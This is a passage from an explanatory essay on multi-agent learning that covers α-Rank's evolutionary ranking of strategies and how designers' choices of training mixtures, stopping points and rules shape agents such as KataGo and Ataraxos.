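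If the agents share the whole reward, the team's average score is a fixed function of all their parameters, and a designer who trains the whole team can maximize it. Sokota and colleagues applied the methods behind Ataraxos to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Two copies of the resulting agent averaged 24.65 points out of 25. But different teams can reach the best score with different conventions, so a player from one perfect team might do badly in another. The driving agents that ignored the right of way in Tartu had a similar problem, since their habits worked only with drivers who shared them.

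### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, propose a different answer to the question of where learning leads. They see three problems with the Nash equilibrium as a standard for evaluating agents: it is hard to compute in general games, a game can have several, and learning may never reach one. Their method simulates evolution instead:

1. Give each player in the game a population whose members all use one strategy.
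2. Introduce a single mutant with a different strategy into one of the populations.
3. Let members copy one another, favoring higher payoffs, until the mutant's strategy has either taken over or died out.
4. Repeat, and rank the strategies by the share of time that the populations spend on them in the long run.

If a population has m members and the mutant's payoff is higher by Δ, the mutant takes over with probability

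(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

The number α determines how strongly copying depends on payoffs. In a population of 50 with αΔ = 0.1, the mutant has a 9.6 percent chance of taking over. The chance is 2 percent for a mutant with no advantage and 0.07 percent for one with an equally large disadvantage.

As α grows, the populations almost never move to a worse strategy. They eventually enter a set of strategy combinations that they keep moving among and don't leave, which Omidshafiei and colleagues call a Markov-Conley chain. The set may be a single combination or a cycle. In the version of Shapley's game described earlier, where a win scores 2, a loss 1 and a draw 0, the loser of any pairing can switch to a move that wins. The populations therefore cycle forever through the six pairings without draws, spending a sixth of the time on each. Each player averages 1.5 in this cycle, compared with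 1 at the only Nash equilibrium.

By this standard, a learner that goes around such a cycle has already reached its target. The recurring set is a kind of fixed target, since it stays the same as long as the payoffs do. But it is only where a particular evolutionary process ends up, which may not be a desirable outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it consists of mutual defection.

α-Rank's result also depends on which strategies the researcher includes and, unlike the Nash mixture, it is sensitive to duplicates. The population spends a third of its time on each of rock, paper and scissors, but if scissors is entered twice, it spends 40 percent on rock and 20 percent on each of the other three entries. The second scissors entry doubles the rate at which scissors replaces paper, so the population spends less time on paper.

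### What the designers decide

Payoffs and learning rules still don't determine the outcome of training, because people make many of the choices. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, the defender played 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would stay good at ordinary Go. KataGo's developer, who cared more about ordinary strength, devoted a few tenths of a percent of training to positions from the attacks. The two programs had the same rules and reward for winning but trained on different mixtures of situations.

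Designers also decide when to stop training. Tseng and colleagues ended each round of defense when the defender's win rate stopped rising, and each attack when the attacker won most of its games or reached its computing budget. If a learner is cycling through strategies, the stopping point determines which one it ends up with. Designers can also choose to reset learners. AlphaStar's exploiters repeatedly went back to imitating humans, and Tseng and colleagues started some attackers from an early version of the original adversary to find different weaknesses.

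Even the rules of the game can differ between training and use. On Stratego's main website, a game is a draw after 200 moves without a battle. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos with a limit of 100 and found that it played better under the 200-move rule, perhaps because the shorter limit discouraged aimless moves.

Natural selection involves no such decisions. Predators, parasites and rivals affect which types survive, but nobody sets the proportions in which an animal meets them, returns a lineage to an earlier state, or picks one generation to keep. A plant breeder who saves seed only from chosen plants is a closer comparison.

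Breeders also judge the result by their own standard, as do AI researchers, who test agents against fixed reference programs, human champions and new attackers, and change the training method if the results disappoint them. This outside standard may be steadier than anything in the agents' own objective, but it affects training only through the tests someone thinks to run. KataGo's reward for winning games against itself did not reveal its blind spot. In February 2024 its developer added positions from two newer attacks to the training games, but a later attacker beat the May 2024 version.
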